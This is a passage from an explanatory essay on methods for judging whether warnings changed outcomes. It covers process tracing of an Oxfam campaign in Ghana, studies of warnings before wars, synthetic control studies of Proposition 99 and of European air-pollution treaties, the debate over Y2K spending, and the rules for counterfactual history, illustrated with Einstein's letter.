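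Oxfam (2013) reports that the evaluation found strong causal evidence linking the campaign to the new count but no significant contribution to political support for free care before the elections. Evaluators score a campaign's contribution to each outcome under Oxfam's *Process Tracing* (2013), a draft protocol for these evaluations. The Ghana campaign averaged 3.34, compared with 4.67 for a Tanzanian project whose outcomes, the evaluators concluded, would not have occurred without it. An average is a poor summary here because the campaign apparently corrected a statistic but failed at the larger task of changing how Ghana pays for health care.

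The coalition's figure of 18% was also well below the government's revised 34%, so a warning can evidently prompt a correction even when its own figure is inaccurate.

Punton and Welle describe the campaign's theory as a chain of events. Civil society organisations campaign together, the public learns about the scheme's faults and demands free care, politicians who want public support come to favour it, and the government changes its policies. They point out that the case for the chain is only as strong as the evidence for its weakest link, but that a broken chain does not prove the campaign had no effect, because it may have worked by another route. The new count looks like an example, since officials could read the report and check their records without any public pressure.

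### Cost and bias

Methods that rely on a control group are poorly suited to evaluating campaigns. Punton and Welle (2015), in *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns*, explain that the route from advocacy to policy is usually unpredictable and that campaigners often have to change their goals along the way. Process tracing needs no control group, but Welle and Punton (2015) warn in a blog post, *Process Tracing in Impact Evaluation*, that it can take a lot of time, requires considerable knowledge of the campaign, and is hard to apply when the outcome is not fully known.

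Punton and Welle also acknowledge that classifying evidence is subjective, since one researcher's straw in the wind may look like a smoking gun to another. Evaluators should ideally specify their tests before collecting evidence, but Punton and Welle expect that evaluators will have to devise some afterwards. They recommend being open about the sources and the tests. That lets a sceptic challenge the classification of the Geneva speech, but it doesn't help if the evaluator never looked for evidence against the campaign.

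Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2016), in *Process Tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, reworked the Ghana case partly to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. They set explicit criteria for collecting data, used Bayesian updating to measure confidence, and put each claim about the campaign's contribution through a symbolic trial. The evaluator Rick Davies liked the approach but noted that it is hard to explain, so non-specialists may still have to trust the evaluator's judgment. He also wondered what happens to claims the evidence does not support.

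Oxfam partly avoids selection bias by picking the projects it reviews at random instead of choosing its favourites. But it left one of the four policy projects sampled that year, in Mozambique, out of its results because politicians had made the relevant decisions in private and the evaluator could not get enough evidence to reach a credible conclusion. If secretive governments are harder to influence, dropping such cases makes campaigns look more effective than they are.

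Comparing many evaluations can reveal patterns that a single one cannot. In *Influencing Policy and Civic Space*, Shephard, Ellersiek and colleagues (2018) reviewed 24 of Oxfam's evaluations and judged that 8 of the 15 attempts to change policy had succeeded. All eight successes involved some direct work with policymakers, though such work was not enough by itself. None occurred in countries with tighter restrictions on civil society. With only 15 attempts, these patterns are suggestive at best, and the success rate does not show how many of the policies would have changed anyway.

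### Notice, acceptance and mobilisation

Everyone agreed that the document the Ghanaian campaigners published was a warning, but with wars it is often unclear whether anyone gave a warning at all. According to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), the political scientist Christoph Meyer repeatedly came across the claim that decision-makers had disregarded excellent early warnings of a disaster. He wondered whether the warnings had been that good and whether officials had ignored them completely.

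Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Warning about War*, studied warnings about four conflicts: Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. They followed warnings to the American, British and German governments and to the United Nations, the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. They traced events over time within cases and compared the cases with each other.

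They separate three effects that a warning can have on officials: noticing it (paying attention to it), accepting it (shifting their attitudes towards what it claims), and mobilising (beginning to push for action to prevent or limit the violence). An official who never opened a cable, one who read it and thought it alarmist, and one who believed it but could not get a minister's time would all leave the same public record of inaction. Researchers can tell these cases apart only through private records or interviews. Mobilisation does not guarantee success, because officials can press hard for a policy that nobody adopts or that does not work.

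The book covers warnings from diplomats, desk officers and intelligence analysts inside governments, and from journalists and aid workers outside them. In the closing chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019), Meyer and colleagues point out that outside warnings influence inside ones. An ambassador's cable may draw heavily on a newspaper report. A researcher who counts the two as independent warnings will then overstate how much evidence officials had, and one who finds only the cable in the archive will underestimate the journalist's influence.

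Their main protection against hindsight is to check whether what people wrote at the time amounted to a warning or only reported signs of tension. They also investigate how persuasive a warning was, rather than assuming it from how convincing it looks today. Across their cases, most of the analyses that officials received were not clearly presented as warnings, or the warning was hedged or buried in routine reporting.

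This safeguard helps, but all four conflicts broke out, so the book cannot show how officials treat similar warnings about wars that never happen.

### Georgia in 2008

In August 2008 Russia and Georgia fought a five-day war over South Ossetia, a separatist region of Georgia. A few months earlier, people had also warned of conflict over Abkhazia, Georgia's other separatist region. In *Explaining Differences in Persuasiveness* (2019), Meyer and colleagues examine who warned whom within the EU, and how far each member state noticed the warnings, accepted them and mobilised in response.

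They conclude that the warnings about Abkhazia were partly successful, so this was not a classic case of failed warning. The impact varied considerably from one member state to another. A study that looked only at the outbreak of war would have missed both findings.

This variation is useful because the crisis itself cannot explain why governments responded differently to warnings about it. The explanation must lie in the governments or in how the warnings reached them. The two regions allow a second comparison, between different warnings to the same governments. Neither comparison isolates a single cause, because member states differ in many ways and by August officials had already lived through the alarm over Abkhazia.

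Meyer and colleagues give three reasons for the pattern. Events in Georgia were relatively easy to judge. Member states differed in how receptive they were because they saw different threats and wanted different policies. Officials also considered the source's track record and whether national bias might have influenced the warning when assessing its credibility.

The partial success over Abkhazia means that some officials responded, but it does not establish that their response kept the peace there for those months. To show that, a researcher would need evidence about Russian and Georgian decisions as well as European ones.

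### Why political will is not enough

If lack of will fully explained the inaction over Rwanda, the records should show that officials received clear warnings, believed them and chose not to act. In *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias*, Meyer and colleagues find that most of the usual sources contained no real warning. They also conclude that the situation was harder to diagnose than later writers allowed, and that communicating a warning persuasively was at least as much of a problem as the will and ability to respond.

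"Lack of will" is also easy to misuse as an explanation. If the only evidence for it is that governments did nothing, it doesn't explain why they did nothing, because it would fit every case of inaction.

Defenders of the older view have a reasonable reply, which is that officials who don't want to intervene have a motive to find warnings unconvincing. Disbelief may then be a symptom of missing will. The book leaves room for this. In their closing chapter, Meyer and colleagues name six main factors that shape whether a warning persuades:

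- how hard the case is to diagnose
- how much is politically at stake in the country concerned
- the ability and credibility of the warners inside government
- how engaged a small group of highly capable and credible outsiders is
- how many other issues compete for attention
- existing policy biases

The second and the last are both close to what other writers call political will, so the book's evidence counts against political will as a sufficient explanation but does not show that it was unimportant. To tell whether officials honestly doubted a warning or doubted it because that was convenient, a researcher would need evidence of how the same officials treated equally ambiguous warnings that suited them.

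### Longer delays and contested science

Much of this also applies to warnings about technology. Researchers can ask whether a company or ministry noticed a warning, accepted it and mobilised, and check what the warning said before its subject became famous. They can compare recipients of the same warning, as in Georgia. The Ghana case suggests looking for small, specific changes as well as the large one the warners wanted, and paying special attention to people who first dismissed a warning and later credited it.

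The main obstacle is delay, because a warning about a technology may come decades before the harm, whereas warnings of war may concern the next few weeks or months. If there is a 10% chance each year that something else would prompt the same response, the chance that the response would have come anyway is 19% over two years and 88% over twenty. Long delays also make the three stages harder to trace, because the people who notice a warning may have retired before anyone mobilises, and their successors may have learned the idea from a textbook without knowing where it came from.

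New evidence will also have arrived in the meantime. The Ghanaian authority could check a claim about its membership against its own records. Nobody can check a forecast of harm thirty years away like that, so governments often wait for further research, which may be what persuades them. The original warning then deserves credit only if it prompted that research.

Acceptance of a warning is harder to judge when the science is contested. The situation in Georgia was fairly easy to read, so if a government was not persuaded, there is some reason to look to its preferences for an explanation. But when specialists disagree about a technology, an official who rejects a warning may be reasoning well. Officials may also accept a warning only in part. A minister who sees a 10% chance of disaster might fund research but refuse a ban, and a researcher who records only belief or disbelief would misread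 that decision. Track records are also less useful, because forecasters whose predictions take decades to test have hardly any record for officials to examine.

Comparing governments that all received a warning can show which of them it persuaded, but finding out what they would have done without it requires comparing them with governments that did not receive it.

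## Synthetic control: building a comparison for a single case

Governments that act on a warning usually already differed from those that don't, so simply comparing the two can mislead. Economists have developed methods that allow for such differences when an event, typically a new law, affects one place and not others. These methods measure outcomes such as tonnes of pollution or packs of cigarettes, so they mostly apply to the last steps in the chain from warning to reduced harm. Unlike process tracing, they can estimate the size of an effect.

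### Subtracting the shared trend

In November 1988, California voters passed Proposition 99, which raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and set the money aside for health and anti-smoking education. Cigarette sales then fell, but national trends were already pushing them down, as the online tutorial *The Synthetic Control Method in Stata* points out. Comparing California before and after the law would therefore attribute to the law a decline that was happening anyway.

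Difference-in-differences removes a shared trend by subtracting the change in a comparison group. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, cite figures showing that Californians smoked 22.5 fewer packs a year per person than the national average before the law, and 40.4 fewer ten years later. The estimated effect is the growth in the gap:

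40.4 − 22.5 = 17.9 packs a year.

The answer is right only if California's sales would have moved in parallel with other states' sales without the law, and in earlier years they had not. Between 1980 and 1988, yearly sales fell by 30.1 packs per person in California but by only 22.4 in the 38 states that Abadie and colleagues used for comparison. The same subtraction over those years would show an effect of 7.7 packs per person, even though the law did not yet exist.

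### Choosing the weights

Synthetic control replaces the ordinary comparison group with a weighted average of other places, chosen to match the affected place before the event. This average often resembles the affected place better than any single place does. The method first appeared in a 2003 study of the economic cost of terrorism in Spain's Basque Country, which used a weighted average of two other Spanish regions to represent the Basque economy without terrorism.

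The unaffected places that could go into the mixture form the donor pool. Suppose there are n of them. If Y₀ₜ is the outcome in the affected place in year t, Y₁ₜ is the outcome in the first donor, and w₁ is the weight on that donor, then the estimated effect in year t is

Y₀ₜ − (w₁Y₁ₜ + w₂Y₂ₜ + … + wₙYₙₜ).

The weights in a synthetic control cannot be negative and must add up to one, so its outcome stays within the range of the donors' outcomes. Regression weights can be negative, so a regression estimate can fall outside that range. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) shows that a regression estimate of West Germany's income without reunification puts negative weights on Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain, which means that higher income in Greece would lower the estimate for West Germany.

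To find the weights, the researcher lists characteristics that help predict the outcome, including its own past values. A computer then searches for the weights that minimise

v₁d₁² + v₂d₂² + … + vₖdₖ²,

where d₁ is the difference between the affected place and the synthetic control on the first characteristic, and v₁ is the importance of matching it. The importance values can also come from the data. The researcher splits the years before the event into two periods, fits synthetic controls to the earlier one using many different sets of values, and keeps the set that best predicts the later one.

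The invented country that banned an industrial solvent in 1975 can serve as an example. Suppose that it used 70 tonnes per million people in 1965 and 60 in 1974. Country A used 100 and then 90, and country B used 50 and then 40. Neither is a good match, but a mixture of 40% A and 60% B fits exactly:

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70 and 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 40 = 60.

By 1980, A uses 80 tonnes per million people and B uses 35, and neither has passed a ban. The synthetic control therefore uses 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 35 = 53 tonnes. If the country with the ban uses 5 tonnes, the ban has cut its use by an estimated 48 tonnes per million people.

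The same figures can help estimate acceleration. If the synthetic control did not fall to 5 tonnes until 1990, the ban brought that level forward by ten years. That estimate would be less reliable than the one for 1980, because it assumes A and B still provided a good comparison fifteen years after the ban.

Matching on past outcomes also helps account for unmeasured characteristics. Some states may be more health-conscious than others, for example, and this may affect smoking more in some years than in others. Difference-in-differences removes the influence of such a trait only if it stays constant. If a mixture of states tracks California closely for many years while the trait's influence rises and falls, the mixture probably resembles California in that trait too. Two years of data, as in the solvent example, would be far too few, because with a short record and a large donor pool, some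 mixture will fit by luck.

### Proposition 99

Abadie and colleagues had annual sales figures from 1970 to 2000, including 19 years before the law took effect in January 1989. They excluded Massachusetts, Arizona, Oregon and Florida, which had started large anti-smoking programmes, and seven states that had raised cigarette taxes by at least 50 cents. They also excluded the District of Columbia. These exclusions left 38 donor states.

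The study matched California to other states on cigarette prices, income, beer consumption, the share of the population aged 15 to 24, and cigarette sales in three earlier years. Only five states received weight: Utah (0.334), Nevada (0.234), Montana (0.199), Colorado (0.164) and Connecticut (0.069). The smoking record of this weighted combination was much closer to California's than the donor pool average was, even though Utah, the state with the most weight, is not an obvious match.

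| Packs sold per person | California | Synthetic California | Average of the 38 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 127.1 | 127.0 | 132.8 |
| 1980 | 120.2 | 120.4 | 136.6 |
| 1988 | 90.1 | 91.6 | 114.2 |

After 1988, cigarette sales in California fell below those in the synthetic California. Between 1989 and 2000 they averaged almost 20 packs per person a year lower, a reduction of about 25%, and by 2000 the gap had grown to about 26 packs. An earlier regression study estimated an effect of about 14 packs by 1997, compared with 24 in the synthetic control estimate for the same year. Abadie and colleagues think the estimates differ partly because the earlier study compared California with all other states, including those that had copied its programme.

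The estimate covers the law and everything that followed from it, including about 140 local ordinances against smoking in restaurants. It does not cover the health warnings that had made such a law popular, because people in Utah and Nevada had heard them too, and their effect on smoking there is already part of the synthetic California. Estimating the warnings' effect would require donor states where nobody had heard that smoking was dangerous.

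### Placebo tests

A gap of 26 packs might be a common error with this method. To find out, Abadie and colleagues pretended that each of the 38 donor states in turn had passed the law, built a synthetic control for it from the remaining states and California, and measured the gap after 1988. Since none of those states had such a programme, their gaps show how far a state can drift from its synthetic control for other reasons.

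Some states are hard to match. New Hampshire had the highest sales in the donor pool every year before the law, so no average of other states could reach its level, and its synthetic control was typically wrong by nearly 60 packs. A large gap there after 1988 would not be evidence of a change. The test therefore divides each state's average squared error after 1988 by its average squared error before. California's ratio was about 130, higher than any other state's. Its synthetic control had typically missed by less than 2 packs before the law and by about 20 afterwards.

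The p-value is the share of all units, including the affected one, whose ratio is at least as large as the affected unit's. California came first among 39 states, so its p-value is

1 / 39 ≈ 0.026.

The p-value calculation always includes the affected unit, so with n donors the p-value can't be smaller than 1 / (n + 1). A researcher needs at least 19 donors to reach the conventional threshold of 0.05. With four donors, the p-value can't fall below 0.2 however large the effect, which would be a serious problem for anyone studying the handful of AI companies.

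A p-value of 0.026 means that if the law had no effect and the state had been chosen at random, California would have had about a 1 in 39 chance of ranking first. But states don't adopt tobacco laws at random, and Abadie notes that it is often hard to describe what random assignment would mean. He asks of the German reunification study, "France would reunify with whom?" The ranking is therefore best read as a check on whether the estimate is unusual compared with the method's ordinary errors.

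Researchers can also spoil the test by trying many sets of characteristics and reporting the one that gives the best result. According to the textbook *Causal Inference*, a study by Ferman, Pinto and Possebom found that when an event has no effect, the chance that at least one common version of the analysis will find an effect significant at the 5% level can be as high as 14%, and was still about 13% with 400 periods of data before the event. The textbook repeats their advice to report results for several versions. Abadie also suggests calculating and publishing the weights before the outcomes are known. Researchers who expect a government to act on a warning could do this before any resulting law takes effect.

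### When the method works

A long record before the event helps only if the synthetic control fits that record well, and Abadie advises against using the method when the fit is poor. The outcome should also be fairly steady. If a country's emissions normally rise or fall by 10% from year to year, a law that cuts them by 5% will be very hard to detect.

Each donor should resemble the affected place. The average of a very rich country and a very poor one may match the income of a middle-income country without behaving like it. Donors must also not have adopted a similar policy or suffered a large shock of their own during the period.

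The start date used in the analysis should come before anyone reacts to the event being studied. If companies cut pollution early because they expect a law, the synthetic control will match pollution levels that the law has already lowered, and the estimate will be too small. Abadie recommends moving the start date back to before any anticipation could have begun. Moving it back too far does no harm, because the method estimates each year's effect separately and the extra years will show little or no gap.

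Finally, the event must not affect the donors. Avoiding this effect, called spillover, can conflict with the need for similar donors, since similar places are often neighbours. Austria, Switzerland and the Netherlands together make up 62% of the synthetic West Germany. If reunification drew investment away from them towards East Germany, they became poorer than they would have been, and the method understates what reunification cost West Germans. In the California study, Abadie and colleagues thought that anti-smoking attitudes might have spread to other states, which would also make the estimate too low. Cigarette smuggling into California would have made the estimate too high, but they judged that only massive smuggling could explain the result.

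Warnings are especially likely to break these last two conditions. People may act on a warning years before any law is passed, and a published warning reaches other countries at once. This makes a law much easier to study with synthetic control than the warning that led to it.

Newer versions of the method relax some of its requirements. When no mixture of donors fits well enough, augmented synthetic control uses a regression to estimate the error caused by the remaining mismatch and subtracts it. This allows some of the extrapolation that the original weights rule out. Synthetic difference-in-differences allows a constant gap between the affected place and its comparison, so the donors need to match the place's trend but not its level. It also gives more weight to the years before the event that most resemble the years after it. Neither version corrects for spillover or for a start date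 that is too late.

### Three treaties on air pollution

Economists have applied synthetic control to several environmental treaties, including the one that protects the ozone layer. *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?* (Isaksen, 2018) is a useful example for the study of warnings because the treaties it covers followed a scientific warning that many governments at first doubted. In the 1960s scientists began to link sulphur from continental Europe to acid in Scandinavian lakes. Studies between 1972 and 1977 confirmed that pollution could travel that far, and in 1979 governments in Europe and North America signed a convention on the problem. The convention contained only general principles, and later agreements called protocols added binding targets.

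The Helsinki protocol of 1985 required countries to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by at least 30% from their 1980 level by 1993. The Sofia protocol of 1988 required them to bring nitrogen oxide emissions back to their 1987 level by the end of 1994. The Geneva protocol of 1991 required most countries to make a 30% cut by 1999 in emissions of volatile organic compounds, which evaporate from products such as paint and fuel.

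Countries chose whether to join, and those whose emissions were already falling had the least to lose by joining. Isaksen therefore built a separate synthetic control for each country that ratified a protocol, matching its earlier emissions, income and use of fossil fuels. The emissions figures came from a global database covering 1970 to 2008, which estimates pollution from reported activity, such as fuel use, and assumptions about how much pollution each activity causes. The database uses the same method for every country. Isaksen excluded countries severely disrupted by the collapse of the Soviet Union, including Germany, and the poorest fifth of countries. The donor pools contained 43 to 51 countries.

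The table gives the average amount by which emissions fell below the synthetic control.

| Protocol | Pollutant | Start date used | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | Sulphur dioxide | 1980 | 23% | 22% |
| Sofia | Nitrogen oxides | 1987 | 11% | 18% |
| Geneva | Volatile organic compounds | 1990 | 15% | 20% |

No single country's result was significant at the 5% level. France's fall in sulphur dioxide relative to its synthetic control, for instance, was only the fifth largest when ranked against the placebo tests. But a dozen countries are much less likely to all rank towards the same end by chance, and the average effect of each protocol was significant at the 1% level. This reasoning treats the countries as independent. When Isaksen allowed for the tendency of neighbouring countries' emissions to rise and fall together, the Helsinki result was significant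 only at the 10% level, while the other two remained significant.

Comparing emissions with synthetic controls also leads to very different conclusions from comparing them with the official targets. By 1993 the countries in the Helsinki protocol had cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 49%, far more than the 30% they had promised. But emissions in their synthetic controls had fallen by 27%, so these countries would almost have met the target without the protocol, and it accounts for at most 22 of the 49 percentage points. Under the Sofia protocol, emissions in 1994 were the same as in 1987, while emissions in the synthetic controls had risen by 20%, which suggests that the protocol prevented an increase.

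The Helsinki estimate depends heavily on the start date. The protocol opened for signature in 1985 and came into force in 1987, but Isaksen used a start date of 1980, just after the convention. Governments already knew by then that sulphur was the main concern, and a country that expected 1980 to become the baseline had a reason to start cutting early. Almost all of the gap opened in the first five years. With a start date of 1987, the effect is small and no longer statistically significant.

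Isaksen concludes that studies which start too late miss the effect of anticipation, but acknowledges another reading in a footnote, that countries whose emissions were already falling were more willing to ratify. The synthetic controls cannot rule this out, because they match emissions only up to 1980. If Sweden and Norway took the scientists' findings about their lakes seriously, so cut their own sulphur after 1980, and then joined the protocol because it cost them nothing extra, the gap would look the same. It would be partly an effect of the warning, and the protocol would be another result of the same concern.

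Earlier studies of the Helsinki protocol mostly found no effect. One of them, by Aakvik and Tjøtta, used difference-in-differences and gave each country its own long-term trend, so that only departures from the trend counted as an effect. Isaksen found that the estimated effect disappeared when such trends were added, and argues that the trends absorb a real effect. That is plausible for a policy that works gradually, but it also means that conclusions about the protocol depend on whether to include the trends, which cannot be determined from the data.

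To deal with spillover, Isaksen re-estimated the effects with different donor pools. Countries that had signed the 1979 convention but not a particular protocol might still have copied their neighbours' policies. Removing them raised the average estimated effect of the Helsinki Protocol from 18% to 28%, as one would expect if their emissions had fallen partly because of the protocol. Using only those countries as donors gave an estimate of 17%. Isaksen also excluded Iceland from the donor pools for the two later protocols because it began requiring catalytic converters in new cars in 1995, soon after the European Union did.

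These checks make it unlikely that one badly chosen set of donors produced the results. They are less useful against spillover in the other direction, where factories or dirty fuel move to countries outside the treaty and make the treaty look more effective than it was. Isaksen says that fully accounting for such effects is close to impossible. The Sofia estimate may also reflect the effects of European Communities rules, which included a 1988 law on large power plants and a later requirement for catalytic converters in cars. If the Communities would have adopted these rules without the protocol, the estimate credits the protocol with some reductions that it didn't cause.

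### The Year 2000 bug

Programmers in the early decades of computing saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many systems would read 2000 as 1900. By the late 1990s people were warning of failures in banks, power grids and hospitals. Governments and companies spent as much as 500 billion US dollars on repairs, according to *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004), and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

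Quiggin, an Australian economist who had doubted the danger beforehand, argues that most of the money spent specifically on the Y2K bug was wasted. The main evidence is a comparison between countries. Australia and the United States ran large national programmes, while Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999 and countries in Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored it. Italy and the Eastern European countries fared about as well as everyone else.

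The US government's council on the problem suggested that such countries were less technically advanced and so had less to fear. Quiggin replies that this is absurd for Italy, where computers were widely used, and that countries with older computers should have suffered more, since old programs were most likely to use two-digit years. The reasons for the differences in spending also support Quiggin's argument. People in English-speaking countries read the same alarming reports, and managers there feared lawsuits if anything failed. If countries spent more because of language and law rather than greater danger, comparing them is fairer than it first appears.

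The more serious reply, made in an article in The Conversation, is that software companies sent corrections all over the world, so people who did not prepare benefited from the efforts of those who did. The article gives no figures for this spillover, but a study by a Cambridge computer scientist offers some support. *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999), written three weeks before 1 January 2000, describes a survey of the university's systems, from payroll to medical equipment. Some would have failed without corrected software, and the suppliers had delivered it in time for all the major equipment.

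Quiggin gives two answers to the claim that some countries relied on the work of others. The first is that the claim contradicts the official account, in which organisations had to check vast numbers of individual devices. This is a good answer to people who insisted on checking everything, but a supplier's correction for a widely used program could still have protected thousands of customers who checked nothing. The second is that if relying on others worked for Italy, Australia should have considered it too. It may well have been the better choice for Australia, but it would not have worked if every country had chosen it.

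Some invented figures show why the comparison cannot settle the matter. They give the number of serious failures in two countries of the same size, under two assumptions about the corrections suppliers sent out.

| | Corrections prevented 90% of failures | Corrections prevented none |
|---|---|---|
| No effort anywhere in the world | 1,000 | 100 |
| Country that did little itself | 100 | 100 |
| Country that checked everything | 50 | 50 |

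An observer in January 2000 would see 100 failures in one country and 50 in the other, whichever column was correct. The difference of 50 is the number of failures that the second country's own checks prevented. The worldwide effort prevented 950 failures in that country if the first column was correct, but only 50 if the second was. Comparing the countries gives information about the bottom two rows, but the value of the original warnings depends on the top row.

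A synthetic control could not fill in the top row either. The date change happened once, so there was no long record of similar failures for matching countries, and every country with imported software was exposed to spillover. No one collected comparable counts of failures afterwards, and small failures were easy to miss. The US council noted that over 70% of companies in surveys had experienced glitches before 2000, and that the public had heard about almost none of them.

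Quiggin also makes an argument that doesn't depend on comparing countries. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and the consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur in 1999 and only 10% on 1 January itself. When no failures of critical systems were reported in 1999, even in organisations that had prepared badly, people should have expected fewer failures in 2000. This reasoning is sound, and it suggests that governments could have cut back in the last months. But suppliers had been sending out corrections by then, so the lack of reported failures in 1999 is also evidence about systems that had been partly repaired.

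Anderson concluded that Cambridge would not have been much worse off if it had done nothing, because staff could have worked around every fault that the suppliers had not fixed. If electronic locks failed, for example, the university could fit ordinary ones within half an hour. Again, this is an estimate of the value of the university's own effort, assuming the suppliers still did their work.

The evidence therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that checking everything was poor value for an organisation whose suppliers were already correcting their products. It does not show that the world could safely have ignored the warnings, because even Italy had worked on its critical systems, though critics thought the work inadequate.

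Systems that no supplier could correct would provide the most useful evidence. In the 1980s Anderson worked for a British bank that was installing an American accounting package with two-digit years. The head of computer security warned that the package would start to fail in 1999, beginning with 180-day deposits. Senior managers reacted furiously, and the security chief resigned in February 1987. The bank had made so many changes to the package that it could not install the supplier's later corrected version, and it spent a fortune on repairs. If similar banks in countries that did little left such systems unrepaired and came to no harm, that would be much stronger evidence for Quiggin's view than the quiet New Year in Italy.

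## Counterfactual history and the nuclear physicists' warnings

Roosevelt was the only US president to receive Albert Einstein's letter about atomic bombs, so historians have to reason about what he would have done without it. They cannot estimate this from a weighted average of other presidents. The letter was the idea of Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had foreseen the bomb six years earlier and who also tried to keep German scientists from learning how to build one. Whether Szilárd reduced the danger, as is often claimed, depends on what would have happened if he had kept quiet or spoken more openly.

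### Rules for asking "what if"

The claim that Einstein's letter caused the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, implies that the project would have been less likely without the letter. Historians who avoid explicit counterfactuals usually still rely on them in this way. The historian E. H. Carr nevertheless dismissed counterfactual questions as parlour games. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, summarises the complaint that historians choose their turning points arbitrarily, speculate about what would have followed, and tend to arrive at conclusions they already favoured.

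In 1996 Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging counterfactuals:

- Clarity: the historian states exactly what changes and what is supposed to follow.
- Cotenability: the assumptions in the story are consistent with the change and with each other.
- Historical consistency: the story alters as few known facts as possible.
- Theoretical consistency: the steps agree with well-established theories.
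- Statistical consistency: the steps agree with well-established statistical patterns.
- Projectability: the generalisations behind the story also make predictions that researchers can test in real cases.

A well-known failure of cotenability comes from the economic historian Robert Fogel, who argued that the American economy would have grown almost as fast without railways, partly because engineers would have developed the car sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster replied that a country with the technology to build cars could also have built railways.

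Historical consistency is better known as the minimal rewrite rule. The standard example is the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. Lebow (2000) recounts in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* that the archduke's car stopped in front of the gunman only because the procession had taken a wrong turn, so very little has to change for him to survive. Levy adds that a rewrite is better the more likely the imagined event was beforehand and the less likely the real one was. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 would be a poor starting point for a history without the Cold War, because whatever made the country democratic would have changed much else.

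The rule also covers options that leaders failed to consider. If a message was lost in an office that normally ran smoothly, a historian can reasonably imagine it arriving. But if leaders ignored an option because they thought it too expensive, a historian who imagines them choosing it must also imagine that their beliefs or their budget were different.

In *Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule*, Zhao admits that the rule is ambiguous about which facts should stay fixed, but defends it on the grounds that all the evidence for a counterfactual comes from the real world, and is a reliable guide only if changing one thing leaves most others alone. One of Zhao's examples is *Darwin Deleted*, in which Peter Bowler imagines the nineteenth century without Charles Darwin and concludes that natural selection would have played a much smaller part in the period's science. The historian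 Robert Richards objected that some other naturalist, such as Alfred Russel Wallace, would probably have developed a very similar theory.

Virmajoki (2024), in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals*, argues that scholars worry too much about whether a counterfactual's starting point is plausible. To ask what would have happened if the astronomer Arthur Eddington had not confirmed Einstein's prediction about starlight in 1919, a historian can simply suppose that clouds hid the stars. The harder problem is tracing what would have followed. That seems right for Einstein's letter too. It is easy to imagine the letter getting lost in the post, but much harder to know what officials in Washington would then have done.

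Levy makes eight recommendations, keeping the criteria of clarity, minimal rewrite and cotenability, merging those on theory, statistics and projectability into one, and adding four more. Under the four additions, the historian should describe the starting conditions accurately, prefer short-term consequences to distant ones, look for later events that might have returned history to its original course, and test the counterfactual against a rival one.

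Levy calls events that return history to its course "redirecting counterfactuals". The United States escalated the Vietnam War after a Vietcong attack at Pleiku in 1965, but the presidential adviser McGeorge Bundy remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would soon have come along. People can also redirect history deliberately. Lebow argues that if the archduke had survived, Russia's growing strength would have forced Germany to adopt a defensive strategy by 1917, making war much less likely. Levy replies that German leaders would have foreseen this and had every reason to start a war before it happened.

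A researcher who builds a careful counterfactual may also conclude that little would have changed. Frank Harvey studied how Al Gore would have handled Iraq as president, using evidence about the beliefs of Gore and his likely advisers, public opinion and the failures of US intelligence. He concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war too.

### Four likely steps

Long stories are risky even if every step looks sound. Suppose that a historian makes four claims about what would have happened without Einstein's letter. Roosevelt would not have set up a committee on uranium in 1939. Without the committee, American research would have stalled. With research stalled, the large bomb programme would have started at least a year later. And with a year's delay, the war would have ended before the bomb was ready. If each claim has an 80% probability, given that the earlier ones are true, the probability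 of the whole story is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

Most readers would accept the story because each step is convincing, even though at least one step is probably wrong. Lebow gives a more extreme example, in which Mozart lives to old age, Romanticism never dominates European culture, and the First World War does not happen. With five steps at 50% each, the probability that all of them hold is about 3%.

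The other 59% covers every case where at least one of the four claims fails, including some where the bomb still comes too late for the war, so these figures do not mean that history would probably have turned out as it did. Lebow therefore asks historians to specify whether they are predicting one particular alternative, a group of similar ones, or only something different from what happened. The claim that the bomb would have come later is much more likely to be right than any detailed account of the delay.

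In *When to Use Counterfactuals in Causal Historiography*, Jeong (2025) identifies two situations in which counterfactuals are particularly useful. The first is when one event prevented another, because a historian may mistakenly use the prevented event as the comparison. If Einstein's letter forestalled an approach by another physicist, the historian should still compare what happened with a history in which the letter was not sent, and must show that the other physicist would then have stepped in. The second is when several earlier events seem to have played similar roles, which makes intuitions about causes unreliable. Jeong proposes a sequence of counterfactual tests for such cases. The American bomb programme is one of them, since Einstein's letter and a later British report both encouraged it.

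### Are the rules too strict?

Lebow thinks that criteria like Tetlock and Belkin's would exclude many of the most useful counterfactuals. Theories of international relations mostly concern large structures, such as the balance of power, which a small edit to history cannot alter. The events that a small edit can change, such as an illness or an undelivered message, are accidents that no political theory covers. A historian who insists on both a minimal rewrite and a well-established theory may therefore have no counterfactuals left to study. Lebow also doubts that the field has any well-established theories.

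Levy partly agrees, and accepts generalisations that hold only under certain conditions, along with other evidence such as documents showing what leaders planned to do if circumstances changed. They still disagree, mostly about what counterfactuals are for. Lebow values them for opening people's minds and exposing hidden assumptions, which doesn't require certainty about the outcome. Levy's stricter approach is better suited to estimating a warning's effect, because such an estimate needs some confidence about what would have happened otherwise.

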